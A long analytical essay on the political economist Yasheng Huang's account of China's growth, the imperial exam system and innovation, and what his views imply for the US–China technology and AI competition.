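# Yasheng Huang on China's innovation system and the US–China AI competition

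## Huang's career and his case for private enterprise

Yasheng Huang is a Beijing-born American political economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management. For more than twenty years he has argued that private entrepreneurs, working under a government that was loosening its control, made China's economy grow, and that China's leaders have since credited the state. The argument matters for AI because people who expect China to overtake the United States often cite the Chinese state's power to build, fund and organise. Huang has said much less about AI than about growth and history, although *The China Shock in the AI Era* (Huang 2026) discusses AI and Chinese manufacturing together.

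Huang studied government at Harvard, earning his bachelor's degree in 1985 and his doctorate in 1991. His dissertation was about how Chinese provinces responded to Beijing's investment policies between 1977 and 1989. After posts at the University of Michigan and Harvard Business School, he moved in 2003 to MIT Sloan, where he founded the China Lab and the India Lab. In March 2025 he also became an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, where he focuses on the Chinese economy and technology. His training is in political science, although people often call him an economist, as the Project Syndicate review *China’s Long March Back to Stagnation* does. That training shows in how he uses China's politics to explain its growth, whereas many scholars of China explain its politics by the needs of growth.

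In a state-led model, government directs growth through public investment, industrial policy (support for chosen industries) and favoured firms. Huang would leave most of the directing to independent entrepreneurs. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, can rise quickly under either model, so he looks for the difference in household income and in productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs. Economists usually measure productivity as total factor productivity, which grows by whatever part of output growth added capital and labour don't account for. If output grows by 8 percent, and new machines, buildings and workers account for 6 percentage points of that, total factor productivity has grown by about 2 percent. A country that builds enough can keep its GDP rising for years even as productivity growth falls to zero.

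### The 2008 book and its evidence

Huang made the full case in *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2008). Reduced to its premises, it runs:

1. In the 1980s rural entrepreneurs, most of them private, drove China's growth and raised incomes.
2. After 1989 China's leaders favoured cities, the state and foreign investors.
3. GDP kept rising after that turn, but household incomes lagged behind it and productivity weakened.

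He therefore thinks that the state-led model did not cause China's growth. Huang (2026) restates this argument and extends it to the present in *Statism with Chinese Characteristics*, the book's second edition.

Huang's first premise depends on how township and village enterprises, the rural firms behind much of the early boom, are classified. Western economists assumed that local governments owned them and built theories to explain how public firms could do so well. Huang went back to the Chinese documents and found that the official term referred to a firm's location, not its ownership. According to Ministry of Agriculture figures, there were 12 million such firms in 1985, and more than 10 million of them were private. Most worked in industry and services, according to a review of the book on the history site Not Even Past, and Huang calls the period "the Entrepreneurial Decade". His correction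 seems right, but the count treats a family noodle stall the same as a factory with a thousand workers, so it does not measure output or jobs.

Huang argues that people in China went into business without secure property rights because they cared more about the direction of politics than about how liberal it already was. A private trader risked arrest in 1976. By 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was in charge, and a would-be trader could see that the danger was receding. Huang calls this "directional liberalism". The idea explains why entrepreneurs would flourish under Deng and retreat under Xi Jinping, even though China scores equally low under both leaders on a standard index of democracy and autocracy. Huang admits, however, that he has no data on what rural people were thinking in 1978.

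Huang has better numbers for the second premise, and most of them concern credit. From 1993 the central bank restricted lending to rural businesses. In 1998 the government banned the rural cooperative foundations, village funds that had operated in 38 percent of rural townships in 1990. Huang and his co-author Meijuan Qian compared household surveys and found that about 34 percent of rural households reported having received a loan in 1986, but only 10 percent did in 2002. Rural private investors' share of China's fixed-asset investment (spending on buildings, equipment and the like) fell from 19.2 percent in the 1980s to 5.5 percent between 2002 and 2005. Huang and Qian's regressions link the credit squeeze to a variable representing the policy shift of the 1990s, and not to business factors such as profitability. That variable may also reflect other changes in the same years, so the size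 of the policy effect is less certain than the fall in lending.

Money went to the cities instead. Local governments took farmland at low prices, auctioned the rights to it at market prices and spent the difference on offices, industrial parks and subsidies. Huang traces the method to Pudong, the skyscraper district that Shanghai's officials built on former rice paddies before several of them rose to the national leadership. He also uses it to explain the third premise. Every land sale and tower added to GDP, while the farmers who had held the land received a fraction of the auction price.

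Huang measures the result by dividing the growth of personal income by the growth of GDP. A ratio near or above 1 means that household income kept pace with the economy. He reports that under Jiang Zemin, who led the Communist Party from 1989 to 2002, rural income growth collapsed relative to GDP growth, "in the range of 40 to 60 percent". He grants that rural people did not become poorer in absolute terms.

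The 1980s may set too high a standard for judging later decades. Huang accepts an estimate that about two-thirds of that decade's poverty reduction came from undoing Mao's mismanagement, which could happen only once, so household gains would probably have slowed somewhat under any policy. The trend has also changed direction since then. In ChinaTalk's *Why China Stopped Liberalizing*, an interview from before the November 2024 US election, Huang agreed that inequality had fallen under Xi and that the poorest fifth had done better relative to GDP. He attributed this largely to transfers from cities to the countryside, which slower growth will make harder to sustain.

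Huang's claim about productivity matters most for innovation, but he states it more strongly than he supports it. He told ChinaTalk that productivity "collapsed" once China fully embraced the state-led model, but gave no figure. Fang and Meyer (2025), in *The Arc of the Chinese Economy*, list decelerating productivity among China's problems, which independently supports a slowdown but not a collapse. Huang also distrusts China's GDP figures, and because economists calculate total factor productivity from GDP, his doubt applies to the productivity figures too. If officials overstate GDP growth, the true productivity record is worse than the published one.

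### Who gets the credit

Huang complains that "Xi Jinping and many Western observers agree perfectly" about what produced China's growth. He told ChinaTalk that both credit infrastructure, the government's control of data and finance, and its ability to organise. This belief leads the Western observers to see China as formidable and Xi to expand state control in the expectation of more growth.

Huang thinks both have the order of events wrong. Rural incomes grew fastest before the great building programmes, when private firms could borrow and officials mostly stayed out of the way. In his March 2024 essay *Reflections on “Can India Overtake China?”*, he calls infrastructure "more a result of economic growth rather than its cause". His favourite contrast is between Pudong, which Beijing subsidised heavily, and Shenzhen, which never got much money from the central government and grew through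 the business of foreign companies and local entrepreneurs. He also says Chinese leaders confuse productivity with high technology. Chinese planners, unlike economists, see no productivity gain when a bank moves a loan from a wasteful state firm to a well-run private restaurant.

The order of events does not settle the matter, however, because a port or a power grid can pay off decades after it opens, and the industries in which China now leads the world grew up after the turn that Huang deplores. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang and Alex Yang of London Business School make a version of this case that is hard for him to dismiss, in an interview with Kuo (2026), in *The Platform State*. The starting point, as Sinica Podcast summarises it, is that the dominant Chinese firms in electric vehicles, solar power and increasingly AI are private and compete fiercely on thin margins. Zhang and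 Yang compare the state to a company such as Apple, which builds a platform and sets the rules for the businesses that use it. RAND, the American research institute, sorts the tools of Xi-era industrial policy into 18 instruments, which work through public budgets, finance, the real economy, party ties to firms, and activity overseas. If Zhang and Yang are right, the dominance of private firms does little to support Huang's case, because the state set out to organise private competition. Dan Wang, whose 2025 book *Breakneck* describes China as a country that builds, goes further. He told NPR that it was time for the United States "to learn a few things from China", as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

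Huang's reply partly concedes the point. He told Mazzocco and Barocas (2024), in *China's Post-Reform Trajectory*, that today's subsidies do Chinese companies more harm than good and that these companies are competitive enough to reach world markets without them, but he did not say that support had never mattered. He blamed China's excess factory capacity on rural poverty, which predates the subsidies. Rural households are too poor to buy what the factories make, so the surplus has to be exported.

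Recent figures support his view of the present costs. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that 30 percent of Chinese industrial firms ran at a loss in 2025, and attributes this to the government keeping failing firms alive to meet its growth target. This does not show that the electric car or solar industries would have reached their present size without the earlier help. Huang has an opinion on that question, but neither he nor his opponents have counterfactual evidence.

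### What the 2026 edition adds

Cambridge University Press published the second edition in print on 19 January 2026 and online on 6 February. Its main addition is a third stage, "statism", after the rural boom of the 1980s and the state capitalism that followed. In Huang's view, statism began quietly under Hu Jintao and became overt under Xi.

Huang defines statism by distinguishing revenue rights, a claim on a firm's profits, from control rights, the power to decide what the firm does. Under state capitalism the two roughly went together, and business owners still chose their own projects. Under statism the state takes a share of the control without any claim on the revenue. Xi did this partly by enforcing a long-dormant rule in the Communist Party's constitution that requires a party branch in any organisation with three or more party members. For technology firms, which bore much of the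 crackdown of 2020 and 2021, this means a company can remain private on paper while officials steer what it builds.

The distinction is useful, but it also complicates Huang's own argument. If ownership no longer shows who makes the decisions, the success of a privately owned carmaker or AI company is not clear evidence for private enterprise.

He also objects to how officials pick technology firms. He writes that they assume a high-tech firm is high-tech from the start, whereas Samsung began by selling vegetables. A government that lends only to firms that already look advanced will miss the next Samsung. Xi has lately tried to win back entrepreneurs, but he started from a weak position. Asia Society's *Can China Reconcile Private-Sector Vitality with State-Led Innovation?* puts business and consumer confidence at lows not seen since the 1990s.

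### The India comparison

In 2003 Huang and Tarun Khanna of Harvard Business School presented an earlier form of these ideas in "Can India Overtake China?", published in *Foreign Policy*. China's GDP in 2001 was $1.2 trillion and India's $477 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Asia's Economic Tortoise*, and China had attracted $44.2 billion of foreign direct investment. Huang and Khanna saw that investment as a sign of weakness, because foreigners were filling a gap left by Chinese banks that discriminated against private firms. India, they argued, had better capital markets and was building companies of its own. That success, they wrote, "may enable it to catch up with and perhaps even overtake China".

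So far India has not overtaken China. China's economy was about two and a half times the size of India's in 2001 and about five times by 2023. India has grown faster recently. *Will India Surpass China to Become the Next Superpower?* (Allison 2023) gave quarterly growth rates of 6.1 percent for India and 4.5 percent for China. At those rates, India would need a little over a century to close a fivefold gap.

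In his 2024 essay Huang says that critics misread the article. He says that the editors chose the title and that the text gave no timeline and never said China would collapse. The article's wording supports him, and the press did overstate its claim. The headline of siliconindia's *India will overtake China* (2005), for example, changed "may" to "will". But Huang was not always so careful. A YaleGlobal summary attached to Huang (2006), *China Could Learn From India’s Slow and Quiet Rise*, has him suggesting that India could outperform China over the next 20 years unless China learned from its neighbour. That period ended in 2026. The claim is hedged and the words are the summariser's, so it is hardly a failed prediction, but Huang's point about giving no timeline defends the original article better than his later work.

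Huang also lists what he got wrong. He had not allowed for policy change, and in 2007 China passed a law equalising taxes on foreign and domestic firms, a reform he had urged himself. But this explains less of his error than it seems to, because China's economy was already growing by 10 percent or more a year between 2003 and 2007, before the law could have had any effect.

He also admits a mistake that weakens his argument more. He had pictured foreign capital as factories that crowded out Chinese entrepreneurs, and had not known that foreign investors such as SoftBank were funding Alibaba. Foreign capital, which he had treated as a symptom of the problem, was financing some of China's most successful private firms. But he was early in preferring India's stock market, which has since far outperformed China's.

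Huang now argues that countries should be judged by how fast they grow relative to fundamentals such as education and health. By that standard, India's 6 percent growth is remarkable. But he gives no way to calculate how much growth the fundamentals should produce, so it is hard to see what figure would count against his argument. In the 2026 edition, he stops comparing countries and measures China only against its own past. He still sees one way for India to overtake China in growth, which is for China to adopt bad policies. In 2024 he thought this was closer than at any time in history, even though he still rated China ahead on human capital, entrepreneurial drive, manufacturing depth and the ability to scale up new technologies.

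## Scale and scope in Chinese history

Huang's 2008 book covers about three decades of economic policy. *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) goes back to the sixth century to explain why the Chinese state has lasted so long and why China lost its technological lead over Europe. EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology. Huang argues that the imperial civil service exam, the keju, which he dates from 587 CE, strengthened the emperors, kept the country stable and slowly made it less inventive. He blames the way the exam trained and selected people, not Confucian values as such.

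### What Huang means by scale and scope

"By scale I mean homogeneity; by scope I mean heterogeneity or diversity," Huang said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Yasheng Huang* (2023). A factory achieves scale by making a million identical nails, as does a state that governs a vast territory with one doctrine, one party or one kind of official. Scope covers differences of opinion, ideology, ethnicity and values. Huang thinks a country needs both. In The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, a 2023 interview with the podcast host Kaiser Kuo, he said that India has too much scope and today's China has too much scale. He also blamed America's failure to provide basic health care on too little scale.

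By this definition, scale means uniformity, not size. India and the United States are both huge, but neither is uniform. Huang himself blurs this distinction. He told China Leadership Monitor that China's advantage in the reform era lay in government support, a large skilled workforce and a large market. None of these requires people to think alike, so someone who expects China to win because of its size can accept much of what Huang says about uniformity.

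Scope is also distinct from democracy. Huang finds considerable scope in the China of the 1980s, an autocracy in which five different men held the five most powerful posts and people openly called for political reform. Democracies need some scale too because, as Kuo noted from the book, citizens have to agree on elections and the rule of law before they can safely disagree about everything else.

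A country can also have market competition without much scope in its politics or ideas. The economists Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu compared reform-era China to a company with competing, self-contained divisions, whereas the Soviet Union gave each republic its own specialised task. Huang accepts the comparison but adds that this competition took place under Beijing's firm political control, so China had scope in its economy and scale in its politics.

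Huang has no way to measure the right balance. He conceded to Kuo that finding it is "a bit of a guesswork", which makes it easy to call a period balanced just because it went well.

### How the keju worked

Chinese rulers had examined would-be officials since the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE), but irregularly, often by interview, and only after someone had recommended the candidate. Wendi, the Sui emperor who reunified China in the 580s, made the exam systematic and reduced the role of recommendation. Candidates studied one body of Confucian texts, 300,000 to 400,000 characters long. In the early rounds of the mature system, they filled in missing words and gave the approved interpretation. They wrote policy essays only in the last round, with the emperor as examiner. Huang suggested on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that such a wordy doctrine suited the emperors because memorising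 it both tested ability and taught deference.

Mass preparation for the exam came later. Wu Zetian, the only woman to rule China as emperor, recruited candidates from humbler families about a century after Wendi. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, paid for some 2,300 preparatory schools, nearly one for each of China's roughly 2,400 administrative units. Boys started studying at three or four, often taught by their mothers, although women could never sit the exam. Under the Ming, four or five million people entered each round and 300 to 400 reached the final stage.

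Families made this investment because they thought the contest was fair. Officials removed candidates' names, and some 600 copyists rewrote the papers so that no examiner could recognise the handwriting. Huang and Clair Yang of the University of Washington tested whether this worked. Huang reports in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* that family background had no detectable effect on scores in the first two rounds, which were anonymous. In the palace exam, where the emperor knew who the candidates were, those from rich families did worse. Huang infers that emperors were keeping out men with independent power. However, his measure of wealth is weak. The exam records do not list landholdings, so he and Yang used the number of wives a candidate had. Huang says critics should produce better data.

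Because so many ambitious men sought careers as officials, the state captured most of the educated men. China had scholars, merchants and monks, but in Huang's account it had no organised intelligentsia, no powerful guilds and no church with its own finances. He compares Henry VIII, who needed the Pope's permission to end his marriage, with the Wanli emperor of the late Ming, who met resistance only from his own officials over which son should succeed him. Officials trained for the keju might quarrel with an emperor, but they accepted his right to rule. Before the exam was introduced, emperors often executed ministers who disagreed with them. Afterwards such ministers usually resigned, and coups became rarer.

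The sociologist Dingxin Zhao attributes the durability of Chinese autocracy to Confucian orthodoxy, and the historian Ping-ti Ho attributes it to agriculture. Huang replies, according to Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams*, that the Qin dynasty collapsed despite having its own official orthodoxy, and that China's farmland and geography hardly changed between periods of strong rule and periods of breakdown. Kuo suggested that the North China Plain, which has few natural barriers, would have produced a large state anyway, which would then have needed something like the keju. Huang agreed, but said that size alone would not have made China so uniform, since India is also large.

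Huang argues that the exam discouraged new ideas in three ways. It trained people not to question doctrine, drew talent away from science and technology, and removed the state's political and economic rivals, among whom unorthodox ideas might have survived. The claim about talent has support outside his own work. *Activation and Alignment* (2026), an account of Europe's scientific revolution, draws on the historian Benjamin Elman to argue that the exam attached status and jobs to the classics, while natural philosophy offered no comparable rewards.

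In his summary of *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Huang also credits the keju with spreading literacy, numeracy and a work ethic across East Asia, which proved useful once countries had peace and pro-growth policies. Korea held such exams from 958 to 1894, yet South Korea is now a democracy. Huang explains that independent churches and other social groups in South Korea and Taiwan diluted the exam's autocratic legacy. If so, the legacy can fade, and China's politics today result at least as much from the Communist Party's efforts to preserve it as from the exam itself.

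### The Party's performance targets

Huang sees the modern keju in the way the Communist Party assessed its officials between 1978 and 2018, whereas many scholars see it in the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The Party judged local leaders largely by GDP growth, which gave a vast bureaucracy a single standard that officials could understand and regarded as reasonably objective. Studies disagree on whether growth led to promotion, but Huang thinks this matters little because officials believed it did and worked accordingly. He used to criticise the GDP target, but he now misses it because he has seen the results of judging officials by loyalty to the ruler instead.

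Huang told Kuo that the keju exam and GDP targets for officials are equivalent only as ways to measure performance. The keju reduced scope because it made candidates learn the same ideas. Officials judged on GDP could try whatever raised it, so the target may well have increased scope.

The Party could not adopt the emperors' practice of normally passing the throne to the eldest son. Term limits served as a substitute until Xi abolished them in 2018. Huang regards succession as the regime's greatest vulnerability, because a ruler loses power to his heir if he names one early and leaves the choice to others if he waits.

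### Ten thousand inventions

Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist turned historian, asked why China had led the world in technology and yet failed to industrialise. He and his colleagues documented Chinese science and technology in 27 volumes but never analysed the material statistically. Huang and his Chinese collaborators, with some 40 research assistants, spent six years digitising those volumes and the work of Chinese historians of science. Their database has more than 10,000 entries and runs from about the fifth century BCE to the end of the nineteenth century CE. They counted as an invention whatever Needham had counted as one. They then calculated an index for each dynasty:

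inventiveness = number of inventions ÷ population in millions

The population figures are Chinese historians' estimates, dynasty by dynasty.

SCCEI's *Lessons of History*, a Stanford report on a lecture Huang gave in September 2023, divides the results into three eras. Inventiveness peaked between the fourth century BCE and the sixth century CE, declined until the thirteenth century, and declined again until the twentieth. It was highest during what Huang calls the Han–Sui interregnum, about 360 years of rival kingdoms that ended with the Sui. Historians usually date China's technological decline to the sixteenth or seventeenth century, a thousand years later than Huang does. He told Manifold that the index for the Tang and Song dynasties was roughly a quarter to a third below the earlier level, and that it approached zero under the Ming and Qing.

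Because the index divides inventions by population, it can fall that much even when the number of inventions rises. If the index were 100 in the interregnum and 70 under the Song, for example, the Song would have produced 30 percent fewer inventions with the same population, but 40 percent more with twice the population (70 × 2 = 140). Dividing by population makes sense for judging whether Chinese society made individuals less inventive, but it makes less sense for judging whether Chinese technology was in decline, because any number of people can use the same invention.

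The length of each period may also matter. Lawfare and Yousuf and Garodia's *How China Uses Social Homogeneity to Build Autocracy* both give the formula without adjusting for time. If there is no such adjustment, the interregnum had an advantage over the Tang, which lasted only 289 years, and correcting for it would raise a Tang score of 70 to about 87. Needham's interests may also have skewed the count, because he looked for things that China had before Europe, and fewer Chinese inventions could qualify once Europe was inventing quickly. In his defence, Huang says that he has no independent means to second-guess Needham and that scholars have to build on earlier work.

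### The Tang and the Song

The Tang (618–907) prospered with the keju in place. Kuo described the dynasty as a good balance of scale and scope, and Huang did not object, although he had said earlier in the conversation that China failed to balance the two after the sixth century. China Books Review's *Yasheng Huang on Autocracy vs. Creativity* (2023) also counts the Tang among the prosperous periods in which diversity tempered bureaucratic control. The two views can both hold if the exam was still too limited to do much damage. Buddhism flourished for most of the dynasty, and the Ming schools did not appear until centuries later. On this reading, the existence of an exam explains little, and the harm depends on how completely it crowds out other careers and beliefs.

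Xu, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, attributes the prosperity of the Tang and Song to regional specialisation. Such growth tends to settle into a static equilibrium unless something disrupts it, and Xu thinks China, lacking cultural and institutional innovation, was held back by its own success. That could explain much of the later stagnation, leaving a smaller role for the exam.

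The Song is a harder case for Huang, as he admits. Ilari Mäkelä, host of the podcast *On Humans*, told him on ChinaTalk that many people think of the Song as China's great age of invention. By Huang's own reckoning it produced gunpowder, printing and the compass, three of the "four great inventions" (the fourth is paper). Huang replied that the interregnum still ranks ahead of the Song when major inventions are given more weight. He had explained to Hsu that he and his co-authors drew up a list of about 100 major inventions from historians' research and gave them weights of 50 or 100. The weighting is a serious test, because at a weight of 100 the major inventions together count for about as much as the other 10,000 or so. Yet the three famous Song inventions would add only 300 points to a total of about 20,000, so the result depends mainly on which other inventions historians put on the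 list.

His second reply is less convincing. He says the puzzle is why China had no industrial revolution, and since China never used its inventions widely enough to start one, he sees no reason to count a famous invention for more than an obscure one. But if economic use is what matters, neither version of the index measures it, and the inventions of the interregnum did no more to industrialise China than those of the Song.

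Work by the Chinese historian of science Dong Guangbi partly supports Huang. In *中国科学传统及其世界意义* (roughly, "The Chinese scientific tradition and its significance for the world"), Dong (2015) identifies three high points after the Han: the Northern and Southern Dynasties, the Northern Song and the late Ming. The Northern and Southern Dynasties fall almost entirely within Huang's interregnum. The late Ming is harder to reconcile with Huang's index, which is near zero for that period, although Dong was judging science, not counting inventions per head. Dong also blames political shocks for cutting short China's own path to modern science, beginning with the Jurchen capture of the Northern Song capital in 1127.

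War could also explain the interregnum's record. The period was extremely violent, and Kuo asked whether fighting, more than diversity, had made it inventive. Huang accepted that war increases the demand for weapons but said that demand does not produce the ideas for them. He planned to separate military from civilian inventions, which would do much to settle the question. For now, he can cite the period's advances in pure mathematics. He also cites the Five Dynasties and Ten Kingdoms period in the tenth century, when China broke apart again, this time under an established orthodoxy, and no burst of invention followed. But that period lasted only 53 years, and Huang himself called this argument a weaker defence.

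### Cause or timing

Huang says he has a correlation and no statistical proof of cause. His abstract for a Harvard talk, *Reframing the Needham Question* (Huang, 2024), qualifies the findings with the words "if valid". He argues that the link is causal because a permanent decline needs a permanent cause, and most other candidates were temporary. Reunification, however, also lasted. The Sui reunited China within a few years of creating the exam, and China has been united for most of the time since. With only one country to study, it is very hard to separate the effect of the exam from the effect of empire. The Han dynasty offers some support for Huang's argument, because it was a largely united empire for about four centuries and falls within his peak era.

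The dates fit his mechanism less well than he suggests. The first decline began in the sixth century, when the keju exam was new and small, so the mass schooling of the Ming cannot have caused it. The second decline fits better, because it began around the time the Mongols, who ruled China as the Yuan dynasty, narrowed the syllabus to neo-Confucianism, a stricter form of Confucianism. The Ming then spread this doctrine much more widely. Economic historians' estimates also show productivity growing under the Northern Song and mostly falling under the Ming and Qing. But the match is imperfect, since the Mongols first suspended the keju and then, Lawfare reports, used it to fill only lower-level posts.

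A complete answer to Needham's question also has to explain Europe. Huang says Europe had the economic competition, rival ideologies and political diversity that China lacked. Miao (2026) summarises a more specific explanation by the sociologist Toby Huff in *关于“李约瑟问题”，我看了三本书*, a magazine column on three books about the Needham question. Huff argues that European law recognised corporations, so universities could govern themselves and scholars could argue without obeying church or crown. He agrees that the keju tied Chinese scholars to the state. But in Huff's view, the decisive change happened in Europe and would have put Europe ahead even if Chinese inventiveness had never fallen.

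According to Miao, Elman objects to taking Europe as the standard and thinks historians should study Chinese interest in nature through the concepts and practices of Chinese scholars. Huang's index partly meets this objection because it measures China against its own past. Huang similarly criticizes Needham because he thinks Needham's date for China's decline actually marks the rise of Western science.

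Reviewers have generally admired the book but worried about its scope. Minxin Pei (2024), in *The China Quarterly*, praised its theory, comparisons and statistics. The Taipei Times (2024) found its treatment of history sometimes too ambitious, and Yousuf and Garodia expect scholars to criticise it for choosing breadth over depth. Huang acknowledges this risk. He told ChinaTalk that it is easy to be systematic about small questions, and that he had tried to be systematic about a big one.

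Huang could also have tested the effect of the keju exam outside China. Korea adopted the exam in 958 and Vietnam in 1075, centuries after China and under different rulers. If the exam suppresses invention, inventiveness in both countries should have fallen after those dates, and a database like Huang's for either country could show whether it did.

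## Openness from abroad and US policy toward China

Huang argues that after 1978 China got from abroad the scope that its own political system did not provide. This is how he explains China's success in building large technology companies and a strong scientific establishment under one-party rule, which would otherwise seem to contradict his theory. He told Mazzocco and Barocas that China balanced scale and scope well from 1978 to 2018, which was rare in its history. If he is right, Beijing can damage Chinese innovation by closing the country, and so can Washington by shutting China out.

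Ilari Mäkelä, who co-hosted Huang's ChinaTalk interview, summarised the book's outside sources of pluralism as globalisation, academic cooperation and the influence of Hong Kong and Taiwan. Huang did not dispute the list, but he did not say what Taiwan had contributed. His argument relies mainly on Hong Kong, foreign investors and Western universities.

### Hong Kong's courts and foreign money

Huang argues for Hong Kong's importance to China's growth in "How to Kill Chinese Dynamism", a commentary that Project Syndicate published on 18 August 2023 and the Taipei Times reprinted. He borrows the economist William Baumol's distinction between inventors, who come up with new things, and innovators, who bring them to market. On this view, only innovation makes an economy grow. Imperial China and the Soviet Union had plenty of inventors but few entrepreneurs. Reform-era China had entrepreneurs,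 but its laws did not bind its leaders and state banks dominated its finance. Hong Kong, a British colony until 1997 and legally autonomous for two more decades, offered secure property rights, independent law and a stock market. Deng's open-door policy let some mainland entrepreneurs use them.

Huang's main example is the computer maker Lenovo. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, founded it in 1984 and provided its first funding. In 1988 a Hong Kong firm called China Technology put HK$900,000 (about US$115,000) into a joint venture with Lenovo in Hong Kong. Lenovo moved its legal home there in 1993 and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in 1994, which raised the money for its investments on the mainland. "Statist Chinese finance was nowhere to be seen," Huang writes. That may be true of the Hong Kong deals, but not of the company's start. Lenovo is still a good example of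 a Chinese company that needed Hong Kong's capital market to grow.

Huang argues that without Hong Kong next door, the same engineers and state banks would not have produced anything like Lenovo. This is plausible, but it is a thought experiment. His broader evidence is where companies register. By his account, Alibaba registered in the Cayman Islands, Baidu in the British Virgin Islands, and ByteDance and the facial-recognition firm SenseTime in Hong Kong. He also cites a 2018 count by the journalist Mara Hvistendahl, who found nine Chinese firms among the world's 20 biggest technology companies. Six of the nine had legal homes or ties in Hong Kong or other places outside the mainland.

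However, companies register offshore for several reasons, including that foreign investors prefer it. An offshore holding company also protects shareholders' claims better than it protects a business operating in China. Alibaba's Cayman registration did not spare it from the crackdown of 2020 and 2021. Offshore registration is therefore stronger evidence that Chinese firms needed foreign capital than that they escaped Chinese law.

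Some of the capital came from outside the United States, including from Japan's SoftBank and the South African media company Naspers, an early backer of Tencent. Huang told *MIT Technology Review* that China was "not that dependent on the US for financing" (Knight 2018, *China vs. the US*). This is consistent with his later argument only if other foreigners could provide what Americans did not. It also suggests that the US government alone could not have cut off this source of capital.

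Eswar Prasad of Cornell University has argued that Hong Kong no longer matters much to China because its economy went from about a fifth the size of China's in 1997 to a thirtieth in 2018. Huang answers that by this logic the US Constitution would be useless because it has zero GDP. He is right that economic size is a bad measure of a court's value, but his reply does not show that Chinese companies still needed Hong Kong as much in 2018 as Lenovo had in 1994.

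Huang and Keyu Jin of the London School of Economics disagree about who deserves credit for the arrangement. Jin thinks China found its own model, which did not require Western-style law and finance. Huang says she has mistaken the freedom to get around the system for a virtue of the system. But officials granted that freedom, and Huang calls their decision enlightened. He therefore gives less credit to state control, but some to the state's willingness to let people leave.

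### Research abroad

Huang told Manifold in 2023 that a Chinese scientist might lack academic freedom at Tsinghua University in Beijing but had it on arriving at Stanford or MIT. Collaboration also saved money, because a country doesn't have to build every part of an innovation system itself if its partners have the equipment, expertise or companies it lacks.

He therefore predicted that as collaboration with the West shrinks, China will still innovate, but at higher cost and in fewer fields. He described this as a decline, not a collapse, and likened only China's direction to the Soviet Union's.

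So far Huang's prediction has not held up especially well. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, describe a stark decline in US–China research cooperation but also place China at the cutting edge of many sciences. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. Neither finding measures cost or breadth, the subjects of Huang's prediction, and scientists who trained abroad in the open years will keep working for decades, so a decline could take that long to appear. But a decline that slow would be of little help in forecasting AI competition over the next few years.

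### Beijing closes the exits

Huang thinks China began giving up these advantages by choice. He says the 2020 National Security Law "eviscerated" Hong Kong's autonomy and with it the legal protection it had given mainland entrepreneurs. Many of them have since gone to Singapore, but he describes them as economic refugees. They are moving their money and families out of China, whereas Lenovo used Hong Kong to raise money for the mainland.

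A case from 2026 supports him. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in mid-2025 and took money from the American venture capital firm Benchmark. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion. According to Sun (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Chinese authorities barred the co-founders from leaving the country and on 27 April 2026 ordered the parties to withdraw the deal, even though Meta had promised to end Manus's operations in China. Manus had used what Huang called China's "escape valve", access to foreign institutions, but Beijing still stopped the sale.

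A Chinese AI company can now raise far more money at home than Lenovo ever sought in Hong Kong in its early years. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, which closed in May 2026. The investors, whom Zhang lists in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, included Tencent, JD.com, the battery maker CATL and a national AI fund. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed 20 billion yuan himself. Huang could fairly answer that foreign capital helped build Tencent, one of those investors. But if past openness has left China with its own rich investors, closing Hong Kong will hurt less than he expected.

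### What Washington asked for

Huang thinks the United States wasted its chance to widen the space for ideas in China. He told ChinaTalk before the November 2024 election that Presidents Bush and Clinton had justified engagement with China on political grounds, expecting the country to liberalise as South Korea and Taiwan had. But American officials bargained for General Motors, General Electric, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and said little when Google left China or Beijing blocked the *New York Times*. Huang would have put the information industry first, because access to Google and Facebook as well as Baidu and Tencent would have exposed Chinese people to a wider range of opinion.

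He also wanted reciprocity. China had state-funded language and culture centres, called Confucius Institutes, on American campuses, so Washington could have insisted on American institutes with the same freedoms at Chinese universities. It could also have asked for equal treatment of newspapers and a better balance in exchanges of students and scholars. Instead, Huang said, US leaders "aimed for the moon and then settled for nothing", and their symbolic meetings with the Dalai Lama and dissidents alienated many ordinary Chinese. He gives Donald Trump some credit for introducing reciprocity, but not for the way Trump pursued it.

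The proposal assumes that Beijing would have agreed. The Party controls information more tightly than it controls car manufacturing, and it feared the open internet Huang wanted. American leverage was probably greatest in the early 1990s, when China badly needed Western investment and know-how. Huang recognises part of the problem. He said that China can choose to engage or disengage, while a democracy finds it very hard to pull out once engaged. When asked about Xinjiang, where the United States has imposed sanctions over China's treatment of the Uyghurs, he said he had no clear view on whether engagement should continue at all.

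### Chinese scientists in the United States

Huang's views on scientific exchange are much firmer. In December 2018 Knight asked whether tighter immigration rules would protect American intellectual property, and Huang replied that they would damage the United States more than China. He said that Chinese students and professors did much of MIT's best research, and that the United States should deal with spies through better policing. In 2022 he co-authored MIT's report on how the university should engage with China.

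By then the Justice Department's China Initiative, a 2018 programme against economic espionage, had brought cases against academics. The FBI arrested one of them, the MIT engineering professor Gang Chen, but prosecutors later dropped the charges, as Made in China Journal's *Troubling the Water* recounts. Huang, then president of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a civil rights group for scientists, discussed the damage two days after the 2024 election on a Hoover Institution panel, *Critical Issues in the US-China Science and Technology Relationship* (2024). He said that more than 70 percent of the Chinese American faculty in the group's 2021 survey were afraid of doing science in the United States. Some had stopped applying for federal grants. The exact share is uncertain because an advocacy group's survey may attract people with more complaints.

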